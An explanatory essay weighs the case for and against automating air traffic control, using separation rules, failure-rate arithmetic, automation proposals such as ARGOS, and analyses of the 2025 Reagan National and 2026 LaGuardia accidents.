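# Automating air traffic control and other safety-critical jobs: the case for and against trusting AI with zero-error tasks

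## What air traffic controllers do and what is already automated

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft on airport surfaces and through controlled airspace, working from the ground and mostly by radio. Their main purpose is to prevent collisions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the order FAA controllers work under, puts separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts before every other duty. Controllers provide weather information and other help to pilots as their workload allows.

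Air traffic control is safety-critical because one mistake can kill everyone aboard two aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry and academia have tried to automate it for more than five decades, but still describes controllers' decisions as manual work.

Controllers divide the work by phase of flight. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing, described the three main jobs to CNN. Tower controllers clear aircraft to take off, land and taxi. They have some displays but mostly look out of the window. Approach controllers work at large screens in dark rooms, where they guide departing aircraft from the tower's airspace into higher airspace and line up arriving aircraft for landing. En route controllers handle the faster, higher traffic between and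 above airports.

Away from the tower, each controller or small team handles a block of airspace called a sector. Near a busy airport, a sector may measure a few cubic miles. An en route sector can exceed 30,000 cubic miles when few aircraft are flying. If traffic builds up, a second or third controller helps, or the centre splits the sector in two. Neighbouring controllers agree on the point and altitude at which each aircraft will pass between them. An FAA controller must resolve any potential conflict with the other aircraft they are handling before handing an aircraft over.

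Controllers direct traffic by giving pilots clearances, a term that in everyday use covers both instructions and permissions. The International Civil Aviation Organization distinguishes the two: a clearance authorises an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, and an instruction directs the pilot to do a specific thing. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) follows this distinction. The controller addresses each aircraft by its call sign, typically an airline code and a flight number such as AZA545, and the pilot reads the clearance back. This exchange establishes only what the aircraft is supposed to do, so the controller has to watch the radar to see what it actually does.

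The separation minimum is the least distance controllers must keep between aircraft. En route, it is typically either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, approach controllers using a single radar may use a 3-mile minimum within 40 miles of the antenna, and 2.5 miles on final approach if the airport meets certain conditions. A small aircraft landing behind a heavy one may need 6 miles because of the larger aircraft's wake turbulence. The vertical minimum in the FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR* is 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 (about 41,000 feet) and generally 2,000 feet above that. Controllers call it a loss of separation when two aircraft come closer than the applicable minimum, whether or not they nearly collide.

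### One crossing conflict

Suppose two airliners are cruising at flight level 350, one flying due east and the other due north, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The eastbound aircraft is 80 miles short of the point where their tracks cross, and the northbound one is 84 miles short. FAA controllers normally assign levels by direction of flight, but all courses from 0 through 179 degrees share the same odd-numbered levels, so both aircraft are at a correct level.

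The two aircraft are now 116 miles apart, but if both hold their course and speed, they will pass within 2.8 miles of each other in a little over ten minutes. When two aircraft fly at equal speeds on tracks that cross at right angles, the smallest gap between them is the difference in their distances to the crossing divided by the square root of 2, which here is 4/√2 miles. To pass 5 miles apart, they would have to reach the crossing 53 seconds apart instead of 30.

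Controllers and software can both spot a potential conflict between two flights by comparing their projected routes, levels and times, but these predictions are uncertain. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, point out that the controller typically does not know an aircraft's mass, its performance settings or how fast its pilot will respond. Radar positions in their data arrive every six seconds, and an airliner can cover 0.8 miles in that time.

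Controllers resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's heading, speed or level, as *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) describes. Slowing the northbound aircraft by about 18 knots immediately would widen the gap to exactly 5 miles, leaving no margin if the wind changes. Turning it to pass well behind the eastbound aircraft gives more room but adds some distance to its route. Sending it down to flight level 330 keeps the two aircraft separated whatever the wind does once it is level, provided no other traffic is in the way. The controller picks one option, instructs the pilot, checks the readback, watches for the aircraft to comply, and tells the next sector if the aircraft will arrive somewhere other than agreed.

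The aircraft were separated throughout those ten minutes. At the start, however, they did not have ensured separation, a state in which aircraft will stay safely apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. If the controller had given none, they would have passed 2.8 miles apart.

Trainees learn this distinction early. Carvell and colleagues, who work partly at NATS, the main British air traffic provider, describe its basic course, which teaches students to leave traffic so that the minima will still be met if they do nothing more. In one of their examples, an aircraft is climbing towards the level of another whose path it will cross. If the controller clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, separation is ensured, because even if the radio fails it will level off and pass underneath. A controller who cleared it all the way up, judging that it would be through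 in time, might well be right, and the radar recording might show a comfortable distance. But safety would then depend on a rate of climb that the controller could only estimate. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) gives the same reason for caution, which is that a controller should allow for losing contact with the aircraft.

Keane and colleagues, whose simulator of British airspace is used to train and test software controllers, measure losses of separation and ensured separation separately. The distinction matters because a program could have no losses of separation while still relying, every few minutes, on its next instruction arriving in time.

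### Gathering information, choosing an action, carrying it out

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a US National Research Council panel, distinguishes three kinds of automation: gathering and combining information, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Roughly speaking, control centres now have a great deal of the first kind and almost none of the other two.

Machines already do most of the work of gathering and processing information. En route displays in the United States combine radar with position reports broadcast by the aircraft, weather reports and flight plans. Trajectory prediction software uses an aircraft's last position, its flight plan and the clearances it has received to calculate where it will be. The standard model, BADA, calculates the rate of climb by multiplying the surplus of thrust over drag by speed and dividing by weight, with corrections for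 temperature and for the energy that goes into changing speed. The controller does not know the aircraft's weight, so the result is an estimate. Conflict alerts use such predictions to warn the controller when two aircraft look likely to come too close. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Improved Performance in the Provision of Separation* (2019), from the European research programme for air traffic, also covers conformance monitoring, which compares what an aircraft is doing with what it was cleared to do.

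Sources differ slightly on whether today's tools suggest actions to controllers. Carvell and colleagues write that the tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do about them. Pritchett, however, mentions systems that suggest how to sequence aircraft into a smooth flow. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, report that the Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-western Germany, introduced a display in 2024 to support conflict resolution. Such displays mark the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the controller chooses from the rest. The claim by Carvell and colleagues is therefore too broad for sequencing, but close to right for keeping converging aircraft apart. European planners intend to go further. *Improved vertical profiles through enhanced vertical clearances*,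 on the eATM Portal, describes a step in which the system would propose conflict-free clearances and controllers would send them.

Controllers still give most instructions by voice. Data link can instead send a clearance to the cockpit as a digital message, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A Fundamental Shift Away from Tactical Voice Clearances* proposes using it much more widely. With data link alone, a person still decides which clearance to send. Maastricht's ARGOS prototype combines data link with automated decisions. In slides titled *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Peter Hendrickx, who heads development there, says the software would separate simple traffic entirely on its own, send clearances by data link, and confirm them by checking the data sent back from the aircraft. Its solutions must keep aircraft farther apart the further ahead it looks, from 5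 miles at the present moment to 8 miles at eight minutes ahead. Carvell and colleagues say ARGOS is the closest any system has come to automating the decision. It was not yet in operation in January 2026.

### What "zero error" can mean

People who call air traffic control a zero-error job may mean any of three standards. The least strict is that there should be no accidents. A stricter one is that there should be no loss of separation, which means aircraft should never come closer together than the set minima. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* treats a breach of the minima in a simulator exercise as an incident even if no aircraft collide, and Keane and colleagues would expect a software controller to keep the minima at all times. The strictest standard is that no instruction should ever be faulty. Human controllers do not meet it, and the NATS training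 course does not require it, since small isolated errors are unlikely to fail a trainee, although a pattern of repeated errors may.

The climbing aircraft shows how much these standards differ. A controller who clears it through the other aircraft's level and corrects the mistake a minute later has issued a faulty instruction, but the aircraft stay separated. If the correction comes too late and the aircraft pass 4 miles apart, there is a loss of separation but no accident. A pilot can also cause a loss of separation by climbing past the cleared level after a correct instruction.

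A system can have many small errors and very few accidents because an error has to get past several defences before it hurts anyone. In a made-up example, one clearance in 1,000 is faulty, and pilots and colleagues miss one in 10 of those. The controller, prompted by a conflict alert, fails to fix one in 100 of the faulty clearances they miss. Luck and the onboard collision-avoidance equipment, which works independently of the ground, prevent a collision in all but one in 1,000 of the remaining cases. The result is one collision for every billion clearances, or for every million faulty ones.

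The multiplication is valid only if the defences fail independently. A shared fault, one defect that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together, invalidates it. For example, if an aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, the controller's display, the conflict alert and the collision-avoidance equipment may all be wrong at once.

Counting mistakes is therefore a poor way to compare a machine with a person. Suppose software issues a tenth as many faulty clearances as the controller above, one in 10,000, but relies on the same trajectory predictor as the conflict alert. When the predictor is wrong, the alert stays silent, so in the worst case it catches none of the software's faulty clearances instead of 99 in 100. The collision rate is then one in 100 million clearances, ten times the rate with the controller. Time is also a defence. The National Research Council's panel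 expected any automation, or something it depends on, to fail eventually, and said the consequences depend on how much more time people have than they need to recover. Ten minutes' warning of a crossing conflict gives people time to recover even if they are quite confused at first.

### Failure rates and 10⁻⁹ per hour

Engineers measure how safe a system is by its failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation or per demand. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means an average of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand copies running continuously would together average one failure about every 114 years. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a single copy would fail about once every 11 years.

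A system with a low average failure rate can still fail early. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt for short periods. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one failure in a billion hours is 63 per cent, and a failure in the first week is unlikely but possible.

Failure rates per demand suit equipment that acts only when a particular event occurs. A conflict alert that misses one conflict in 1,000 has a failure rate of 10⁻³ per demand, so in a sector with two conflicts an hour it would miss one about every 500 hours. Hourly rates depend on which hours are counted. If a sector holds ten aircraft at a time, each hour of its operation contains ten flight hours, so 10⁻⁸ per sector hour is the same rate as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The rate also depends on whether accidents, losses of separation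 or faulty instructions are counted as dangerous failures. Regulators express their safety targets in this notation, and all of the targets are above zero.

There are three main positions on what to do next. Some people would hand the work to machines, starting with routine traffic, as Hendrickx proposes. Others, including Pritchett, would keep people in control because controllers add most to safety in situations that no designer planned for. A third group would have machines advise and people decide, as the National Research Council's panel recommended in 1998 for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk.

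## The case for handing the work to machines

Advocates of full automation want software to choose instructions and send them to aircraft without waiting for a person's approval. The National Research Council's panel put automated decisions on a scale from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores people. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own and, at most, tells people afterwards. The argument for going that far has five premises:

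1. Controllers tire, lose attention and forget things, however good their training.
2. Keeping aircraft apart is mostly geometry and prediction, and computers are better at both.
3. A computer can check every pair of aircraft at once, while a person can attend to only a few.
4. Once engineers correct a fault in software, it stays corrected in every control centre.
5. Controllers are scarce, so the alternative to a machine is often an overworked person.

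Advocates conclude that aircraft would be safer if software kept them apart. Few people in the industry defend this view without limits. Hendrickx, at Maastricht, would give software only the simple traffic. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, thinks AI could do more for passengers in air traffic control than almost anywhere else, but he was talking mainly about quicker journeys (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Delta's CEO says AI's biggest opportunity in aviation isn't inside the plane*).

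### How well the premises hold

Research on attention supports the first premise. The National Research Council's panel listed four weaknesses in controllers: noticing rare events, seeing what they expect to see, predicting complicated flight paths, and holding details in working memory. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cites two more studies in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). In a 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in a simulated control room, people took longer to notice two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path after more than 90 minutes on the task. In 2021, Crutchfield and colleagues measured how long expert tower controllers took to detect abnormal events, and the averages ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. An aircraft approaching at 140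 knots covers about half a nautical mile in 14 seconds and nearly eight in 204.

The FAA has required at least two controllers on overnight shifts since 2018, after several fell asleep while working alone, according to AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026).

Software can easily check every pair of aircraft whenever the radar updates, using the same kind of calculation as for the two crossing airliners. With n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the traffic from 10 aircraft to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Controllers cope by ignoring most pairs, and they usually know from experience which ones they can safely ignore.

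The computer's advantage is less clear in prediction, because software has to estimate an aircraft's weight and its pilot's response time, just as a controller does. But it can at least allow for the uncertainty consistently, as ARGOS does by widening its margins.

Andy Taylor, a former controller who is now chief solutions officer at NATS, argues that a computer can also monitor an airfield from the tower. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes Aimee, a system that NATS subsidiary Searidge Technologies has tested at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi Airport. Aimee uses fixed cameras to monitor the whole airfield at once, while a controller has to look from one aircraft to the next. It flags possible conflicts, and for now a person makes every decision that follows. Taylor says engineers can train it to detect what a controller looks for, such as whether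 an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway.

It is hard to correct people. In 2016, for example, the NTSB asked the FAA to train controllers using two midair collisions from the previous year as case studies. The FAA responded in 2017 with training in "threat and error management", a method of spotting risks before they turn into accidents. The NTSB decided that this training did not cover the lessons of the two collisions. When investigators interviewed the controllers involved in the 2025 collision near Washington, none of them recognised the term "threat and error management". A software update would have reached every tower without anyone having to remember it, though any new mistake in it would also have reached every tower on the same day.

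The evidence for scarcity comes mostly from the controllers' union. Its president, Nick Daniels, told a Senate subcommittee in November 2025 that the FAA was 3,800 fully certified controllers short of its target. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he blamed understaffing for 10-hour days and six-day weeks. The union has an interest in more hiring, but the shortage would be slow to fix because training takes around three years by NATS's estimate. Scarcity is also an argument for hiring people or limiting traffic, and it isn't evidence that a machine is safe. But if understaffing puts a controller on the sixth day of a long week, the machine should be compared with that controller rather than a rested one.

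### Fewer mistakes or none

Henry Romberg, a reader commenting on a NATS blog post about automation, wrote, "Computers never get tired or make mistakes." He is close to right about tiredness but wrong about mistakes, because a computer will apply a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, and even a correct rule can give a wrong result if the data is wrong. Romberg asked only for software at least as safe as today's system, after plenty of testing.

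The post he was answering set a much higher standard, that the machine "needs to be correct, 100% of the time". Another reader, Jonathan Hammond, objected that nobody claims controllers or pilots meet that standard. He wrote that nothing complex will meet it, and that automation could still improve on an excellent safety record without being perfect.

Hammond's claim that software would err less often than people do is the one worth testing. Whether it is true depends on how often people err, but fewer errors would not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Software that issues a tenth as many faulty clearances can still cause more collisions if its faults also disable the conflict alert. So advocates have to show that the whole system, with all its defences, would have fewer accidents.

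### Designs that would do it

In the early 2000s, Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed an automated system later called the Advanced Airspace Concept. A program on the ground works out conflict-free routes and sends them to aircraft by data link. A second, simpler program checks for conflicts only a few minutes ahead. If the main program misses one, the second sends instructions for a quick manoeuvre to separate the aircraft. Controllers still direct aircraft that lack data link and deal with unusual situations.

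Erzberger separated the two programs so that a single software error would be less likely to disable both. But both still depend on aircraft position data, and errors in that data would affect both.

Erzberger's design and ARGOS are both mainly for aircraft en route, where speeds are steady and there is usually time to recover. But according to Scientific American, most airline accidents happen during taxiing, takeoff or landing. Of the two American accidents most often cited in favour of automation, one happened below 300 feet and the other on a runway. ARGOS would not have been controlling any of the aircraft involved, even if it worked perfectly.

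### Reagan National, January 2025

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes a busy tower where one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners.

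About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. They said they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots take responsibility for avoiding an aircraft they can see. The controller approved the request. Because of poor radio reception, the crew had missed the word "circling", which meant that the jet was about to turn towards a different runway. It was dark, and several other airliners were approaching with their lights on. The NTSB concluded that the crew had never positively identified the jet.

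The tower's conflict alert activated about 26 seconds before impact. The controller was in the middle of an exchange with another helicopter and took about six seconds to respond. He asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". Homendy reports that the jet's crew never received an advisory about the helicopter, although Scientific American, writing before the investigation finished, said controllers had attempted to notify both aircraft.

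The accident is better evidence about the limits of attention than about fatigue or understaffing. The NTSB found that the controllers were unlikely to have been fatigued. The tower was below its staffing target, but it had enough people that night to split the helicopter and airliner jobs between two controllers. The supervisor who could have ordered the split had been working his position for more than two hours, with no rule requiring a break, and the NTSB thought he had probably become less alert. The controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, which makes 66 possible pairs. In the last two minutes before the accident, he exchanged messages with only six of the aircraft.

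Whether an automated controller would have prevented the collision depends on the rules it followed. It would have had the data, because the radar was tracking both aircraft and the conflict alert had identified the danger. Without visual separation, the two aircraft had to be at least 1.5 miles apart laterally or 500 feet apart vertically. Software that enforced this minimum would have held the helicopter back until the jet had passed, as would a human controller under the same rule. Controllers relied on visual separation because, as Homendy explains, always applying the standard minima would probably have meant frequent holds for helicopters and some abandoned landings. If the software had also allowed visual separation, it would have accepted the crew's mistaken report, as the controller did.

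Software would have had its best chance to prevent the collision when the alert activated. It could have told the jet to climb and the helicopter to turn at the same moment, without finishing another conversation first. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert with clear instructions would have let either crew act to avert the collision. But the software would have needed to tell this alert from the false ones. Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts are a nuisance, and this tower's alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Ordering a sudden turn each time would create new dangers, especially so close to the ground.

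A more limited form of automation might have prevented the accident. The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, a newer version of the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry. When investigators lowered the altitude at which ACAS Xa starts giving instructions to pilots, the risk of collision in the simulation fell by more than 90 per cent. This system would add a defence without removing the controller.

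The route and the ignored warnings deserve more blame than the controller. A helicopter flying along the east bank of the river at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet from the path of a jet descending to that runway. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on the local routes and airplanes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, including 348 times within 500 feet. Tower staff had repeatedly raised concerns, and the FAA could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its own rules require. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the placement of the route and the failure to act on the warnings first, and the tower team's loss of awareness later, among the additional causes.

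An automated controller would have had to manage the same route under the same pressure to keep traffic moving. Software might have helped more by finding the danger in years of data before anyone died. The FAA told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it is starting to use language models and machine learning to look for risks at airports that handle both helicopters and airplanes.

### LaGuardia, March 2026

Late on 22 March 2026 an Air Canada Express jet from Montreal hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The NTSB has published a preliminary report but has not yet determined the cause.

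AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that the controller cleared the jet to land on runway 4 at 11:35:07 pm and, at 11:37:04, when the jet was 130 feet above the ground, cleared a convoy of emergency vehicles to cross the same runway. Eight seconds later he told the leading truck to stop, and he repeated the call eight seconds after that, but the truck kept accelerating. CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* reports that one of the firefighters heard the first call but did not realise it was for them. The jet hit the truck about four seconds after the last call. The controller afterwards told another pilot, "I messed up."

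The NTSB found that two controllers were on duty on the night of the crash, as the schedule required. In August, ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026) reported an FAA finding that two controllers had left an hour early that night. KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* makes clear that these were not the two on duty. An advocate of automation may fairly say that software doesn't leave early, but it is not yet clear whether the two who left would have made a difference.

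There is also little sign so far that tiredness caused the mistake. The controller had about 18 years' experience and had been on duty for less than an hour. But he had too much to attend to. Delays had pushed traffic after 10 pm to more than double the scheduled level, AP reports. He was handling both the runway traffic and the ground radio frequency because his colleague was dealing with an emergency on another aircraft.

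LaGuardia already had an automatic system, ASDE-X, that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the airport surface and warns controllers of possible collisions, but it gave no warning. None of the seven vehicles in the convoy had a transponder, and they were too close together for the system to track reliably by radar. Homendy said a replay of the system's data showed no vehicle crossing the runway at the time of the crash, according to Firehouse's *NTSB*. An automated controller that relied on this data would have treated the runway as empty.

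Even without data about the truck, an automated controller might have refused to let it cross. It needed to know only that a jet was about to land on runway 4, and it would have issued the landing clearance itself. The jet's position was certainly available, because the red lights at the runway entrance, which come on automatically when an aircraft approaches, were lit when the controller cleared the truck. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they went out about three seconds before the collision, roughly as designed. A simple rule against clearing anyone to cross in front of a landing aircraft would have caught the mistake.

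This is the best evidence for automation in either accident, but it supports an automated check on one kind of clearance much more than a machine that runs the tower. Such a machine would have had to interpret the firefighters' request over a voice radio on a night when, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, another call had blocked a critical transmission from an airport vehicle. If it let the convoy cross later, it would also have had to make sure that all seven vehicles were off the runway before the next aircraft landed, and ASDE-X could not have shown whether they were.

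In *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (Whitley, Lee and Philip, 2026), the former FAA official Michael McCormick says that a system with cameras and AI could have tracked the truck without a transponder and might have given the controller more information. Hong Kong's airport already uses such a system to warn its controllers. Nobody has shown how well one would have followed seven vehicles bunched together at LaGuardia, at night and in bad weather.

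The accident also weakens the claim that a corrected fault stays corrected everywhere. In May 2025 the FAA urged the 35 airports with advanced surface surveillance to install transponders in their vehicles, and federal money was available. Ten months later LaGuardia's fire trucks still had none. Fortune (2026) reports that the Port Authority, which runs the airport, announced in April 2026 that it would install them. Engineers can update the software in every tower overnight, but an automated controller would still depend on equipment that others have to buy and install.

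## The case for keeping people in control

Supporters of human control worry about how software would handle unexpected events, even if they can accept that it would separate aircraft well on an ordinary day. Pritchett, who teaches at Penn State, made this argument in a January 2024 article for The Conversation that CNN also carried. She wrote that technology "can execute only those functions that are planned for during its design", so it cannot change a standard procedure that doesn't fit the situation, whereas controllers can. She thinks controllers add most to safety when conditions are worst, such as when an aircraft has severe problems or a security threat closes a large area of airspace.

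### Landing gear that nobody can confirm

In Pritchett's example, the pilot of a small aircraft radios the tower after being unable to confirm from the cockpit indicators that the landing gear is down. The controller arranges for the pilot to fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels and says, "It looks like your gear is down." The controller also asks for fire trucks to be ready. The aircraft circles back and lands safely.

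Little of this is ordinary separation work. The aircraft will fly past the runway instead of landing, so the controller has to keep its path clear and then find a gap for a second approach. The controller also has to inspect the aircraft through the window and judge how far to trust what they see. Wheels that look down may not be locked, so the fire trucks are still worth having. Software designed only to sequence arrivals and keep them apart could not offer the low pass.

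The example is weaker than the argument, though, because Pritchett also writes that scenarios like this happen regularly, and engineers can plan for anything that does. They could write a procedure for the low pass, train a camera system such as Aimee to check the wheels, and have the software alert the fire crews every time.

Much of what controllers do in an emergency already follows set procedures. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), quotes the ten behaviours that the International Civil Aviation Organization expects of controllers in non-routine situations. They include verifying the type of emergency, ranking actions by urgency and following the prescribed procedures for coordination. Only the last is about creating a solution when no procedure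 exists.

Engineers can plan for known emergencies but not for kinds that nobody has recorded, and these can add up even if each kind is very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 kinds of emergency can happen in a country's airspace, each once in 20 years on average. Controllers will face about ten emergencies a year. If engineers study ten years of records, each kind has a 61 per cent chance (e^(−0.5)) of not appearing in them, so the engineers will miss about 121 of the 200. Those 121 kinds will cause about six emergencies a year that nobody has planned for. Studying 20 years of records would still leave between three and four a year.

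Engineers don't have to foresee every kind of event. A general rule, such as moving other traffic away from any aircraft in trouble, would help in many emergencies nobody had imagined. Pritchett's claim also fits software that follows written rules better than it fits a system trained on data. A language model, for example, will respond to requests its designers never listed.

A learned system may well respond to an unforeseen event, but engineers would still need a way to know beforehand that the response would be safe. IFATCA warns that such systems can act unpredictably, and Scientific American reports doubts that current AI can deal with emergencies unlike those in past flight data.

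Another possible reply is that a machine could handle routine traffic and pass the rare cases to a person. This would work well for the landing gear, because the pilot announces the problem and can usually keep flying while a controller takes over. It would work less well for an unannounced problem, since the software would have to detect that the situation was outside its design. The person taking over would also need time to learn where a dozen aircraft were and what clearances each had received. And a provider would have to keep qualified people on duty, which would reduce the saving in staff even if those people reliably noticed the machine's errors.

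People also handle unfamiliar events badly. The LaGuardia controller made his mistake while the tower was adapting to an emergency, the kind of work Pritchett values. Jalopnik's *Sean Duffy Wants $10 Billion For AI Air Traffic Control Software* explains that the fire truck was on its way to help a United Airlines plane.

One accident cannot show how often improvisation fails, and supporters of human control don't give a success rate. Pritchett gives no figures. NATS's *Human versus Machine* (2015) argues that technology deals well with known failures and people with unknown ones, but acknowledges that no research evidence was gathered for this. Accident reports are a poor guide because successful low passes don't produce them. It is therefore wrong to assume that a person will cope, but it doesn't follow that a machine would cope better.

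### Voice radio and a mixed fleet

Pritchett sees controllers' work as fundamentally teamwork, because they don't fly the aircraft themselves, and she considers teamwork another weakness of AI. Controllers and pilots communicate mostly by voice, and a clearance can turn into a negotiation. Suppose the controller tells the northbound airliner in the earlier crossing example to descend to flight level 330, and its pilot replies that another crew has just reported severe turbulence there. The controller has to find another solution and may need to warn other aircraft about the turbulence.

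The fleet is also becoming more varied. When Pritchett wrote, Reliable Robotics and Xwing were each working to automate the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aeroplane, and planned for it to communicate with controllers over ordinary voice radio. Other companies were developing electric air taxis, which would need very different routes and procedures.

Under Erzberger's design, even a few aircraft without data link would create a lot of work for controllers. If 4 of the 20 aircraft in a sector lack data link, software can instruct both aircraft in only 120 of the 190 pairs. The other 70 pairs, or 37 per cent, include at least one aircraft that a controller must instruct. Software could resolve many conflicts in these pairs by moving the aircraft with data link, but it would then have to coordinate with the controller, who might be about to move the one without.

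Still, voice radio is a poor reason to keep people in control permanently. Software can transcribe speech, and Aimee already analyses transcripts of pilots' radio calls. Voice radio is risky even when people are at both ends, as the blocked transmissions at Reagan National and LaGuardia showed. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor, told Scientific American that data link is very useful for routine messages because it lowers controllers' workload.

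This argument will weaken as more aircraft carry data link, but Pritchett's original point will still apply, because the hardest conversations are about problems that nobody planned for. Malmquist himself doubts that algorithms alone can make creative decisions.

### Who answers for a clearance

When a controller gives a clearance, investigators can ask that person why. With software, responsibility may fall on the programmers, the vendor or the air traffic provider that declared the system safe. IFATCA fears that in some cases it would be hard to say who was in charge.

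One reply is that the law can make the operator or the maker liable. According to IFATCA, courts would then ask whether the technology was defective instead of whether a controller was negligent, and the defences and the burden of proof would be different. Existing law allows for organisational and design liability as well as individual fault, so the reply succeeds for compensation. Legislators would have to write clear rules, but they could do so for decisions made by machines.

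Liability does less to help people learn from mistakes. Aviation relies on staff to report their own errors, under a principle called just culture, which protects people who make honest errors but not those who are grossly negligent or break rules on purpose. IFATCA thinks these terms will need new definitions. Rule-based software has an advantage here because investigators can rerun it on the recorded data and see exactly why it gave a clearance. They might reproduce a learned system's clearance and still be unable to explain it.

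Accountability is hardest to settle when software advises and a person decides. Under IFATCA's policy, controllers are not responsible if an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. But IFATCA expects that a controller who ignored advice they believed was wrong would almost certainly be held liable in practice if the aircraft still came too close. That would give controllers a reason to follow advice they distrust.

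IFATCA wants controllers to bear less responsibility as automation increases and they become less able to intervene. It also wants them to be free to refuse a tool until liability is settled, but acknowledges that each country's legal system will decide who is responsible. Marc Baumgartner, who coordinates IFATCA's work with the European research programme, says liability may be the "biggest elephant in the room" (Baumgartner, in *The future of Air Traffic Management*).

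Accountability is therefore at least as much of a problem for shared decisions as for full automation. Under full automation, if software gives a clearance that no controller saw, it is clear that no controller chose it.

### Aircraft cannot stop and wait

In some jobs a machine that fails can simply stop. An airliner has to keep flying until it lands, and its fuel is limited.

On 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours after a network failure disrupted radio and radar data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the failure affected 17 of the 22 en route centres and that nearly 3,500 aircraft were airborne when the stop began. Controllers and pilots landed those flights safely using the systems that still worked.

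The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later told a House subcommittee that a contractor's technician was trying to install new communications equipment without realising that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the technician forced the change through and set off a flood of signals. NPR describes the result as a complete shutdown, but MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA said some radio frequencies and radar feeds remained available. The difference matters because controllers with no radio could not have given any clearances.

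The failure shows that people can keep working with damaged equipment, but not that a machine couldn't. Losing the radio and radar would have cut off either one. Pilots typically have emergency plans for continuing their flights, according to PhillyVoice's *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all flights* (2026), and they could follow those plans whether a person or a machine had been directing them. A machine could also prepare for its own failure by keeping aircraft in ensured separation, as NATS teaches its trainees to do.

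That precaution gives people less time near an airport. In April 2025, controllers directing traffic into and out of Newark lost their radar for more than a minute, according to Science Friday. Jalopnik reports that the outage lasted 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 180 knots covers 4.5 miles in 90 seconds, more than the 3-mile minimum separation that approach controllers may use. Arriving aircraft also converge on the same runway, and someone has to put them in order before they get there.

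A second machine could take over from the first, as in Erzberger's design, unless a shared fault disabled both. A provider could use people as the backup instead, but that would limit how much traffic the machine could be given. IFATCA warns that automation may lead to heavy traffic that people would struggle to manage safely in a disruption. Suppose a controller can handle 15 aircraft without the software and 25 with it. If the software fails while the controller is handling 25, that will be ten too many, and stopping departures won't remove any of them.

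An air traffic control provider that relies on human backup has to keep traffic close to what people can manage alone, so it gives up much of the extra capacity that automation could offer. To use that capacity, it has to trust another machine as the backup.

### What the unions say

Controllers' and pilots' organisations mostly accept automation that helps their members and reject automation that replaces them. IFATCA's policy says AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (air traffic controller). De Vos (2026) reports in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* that the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation take a similar position on AI in a joint paper.

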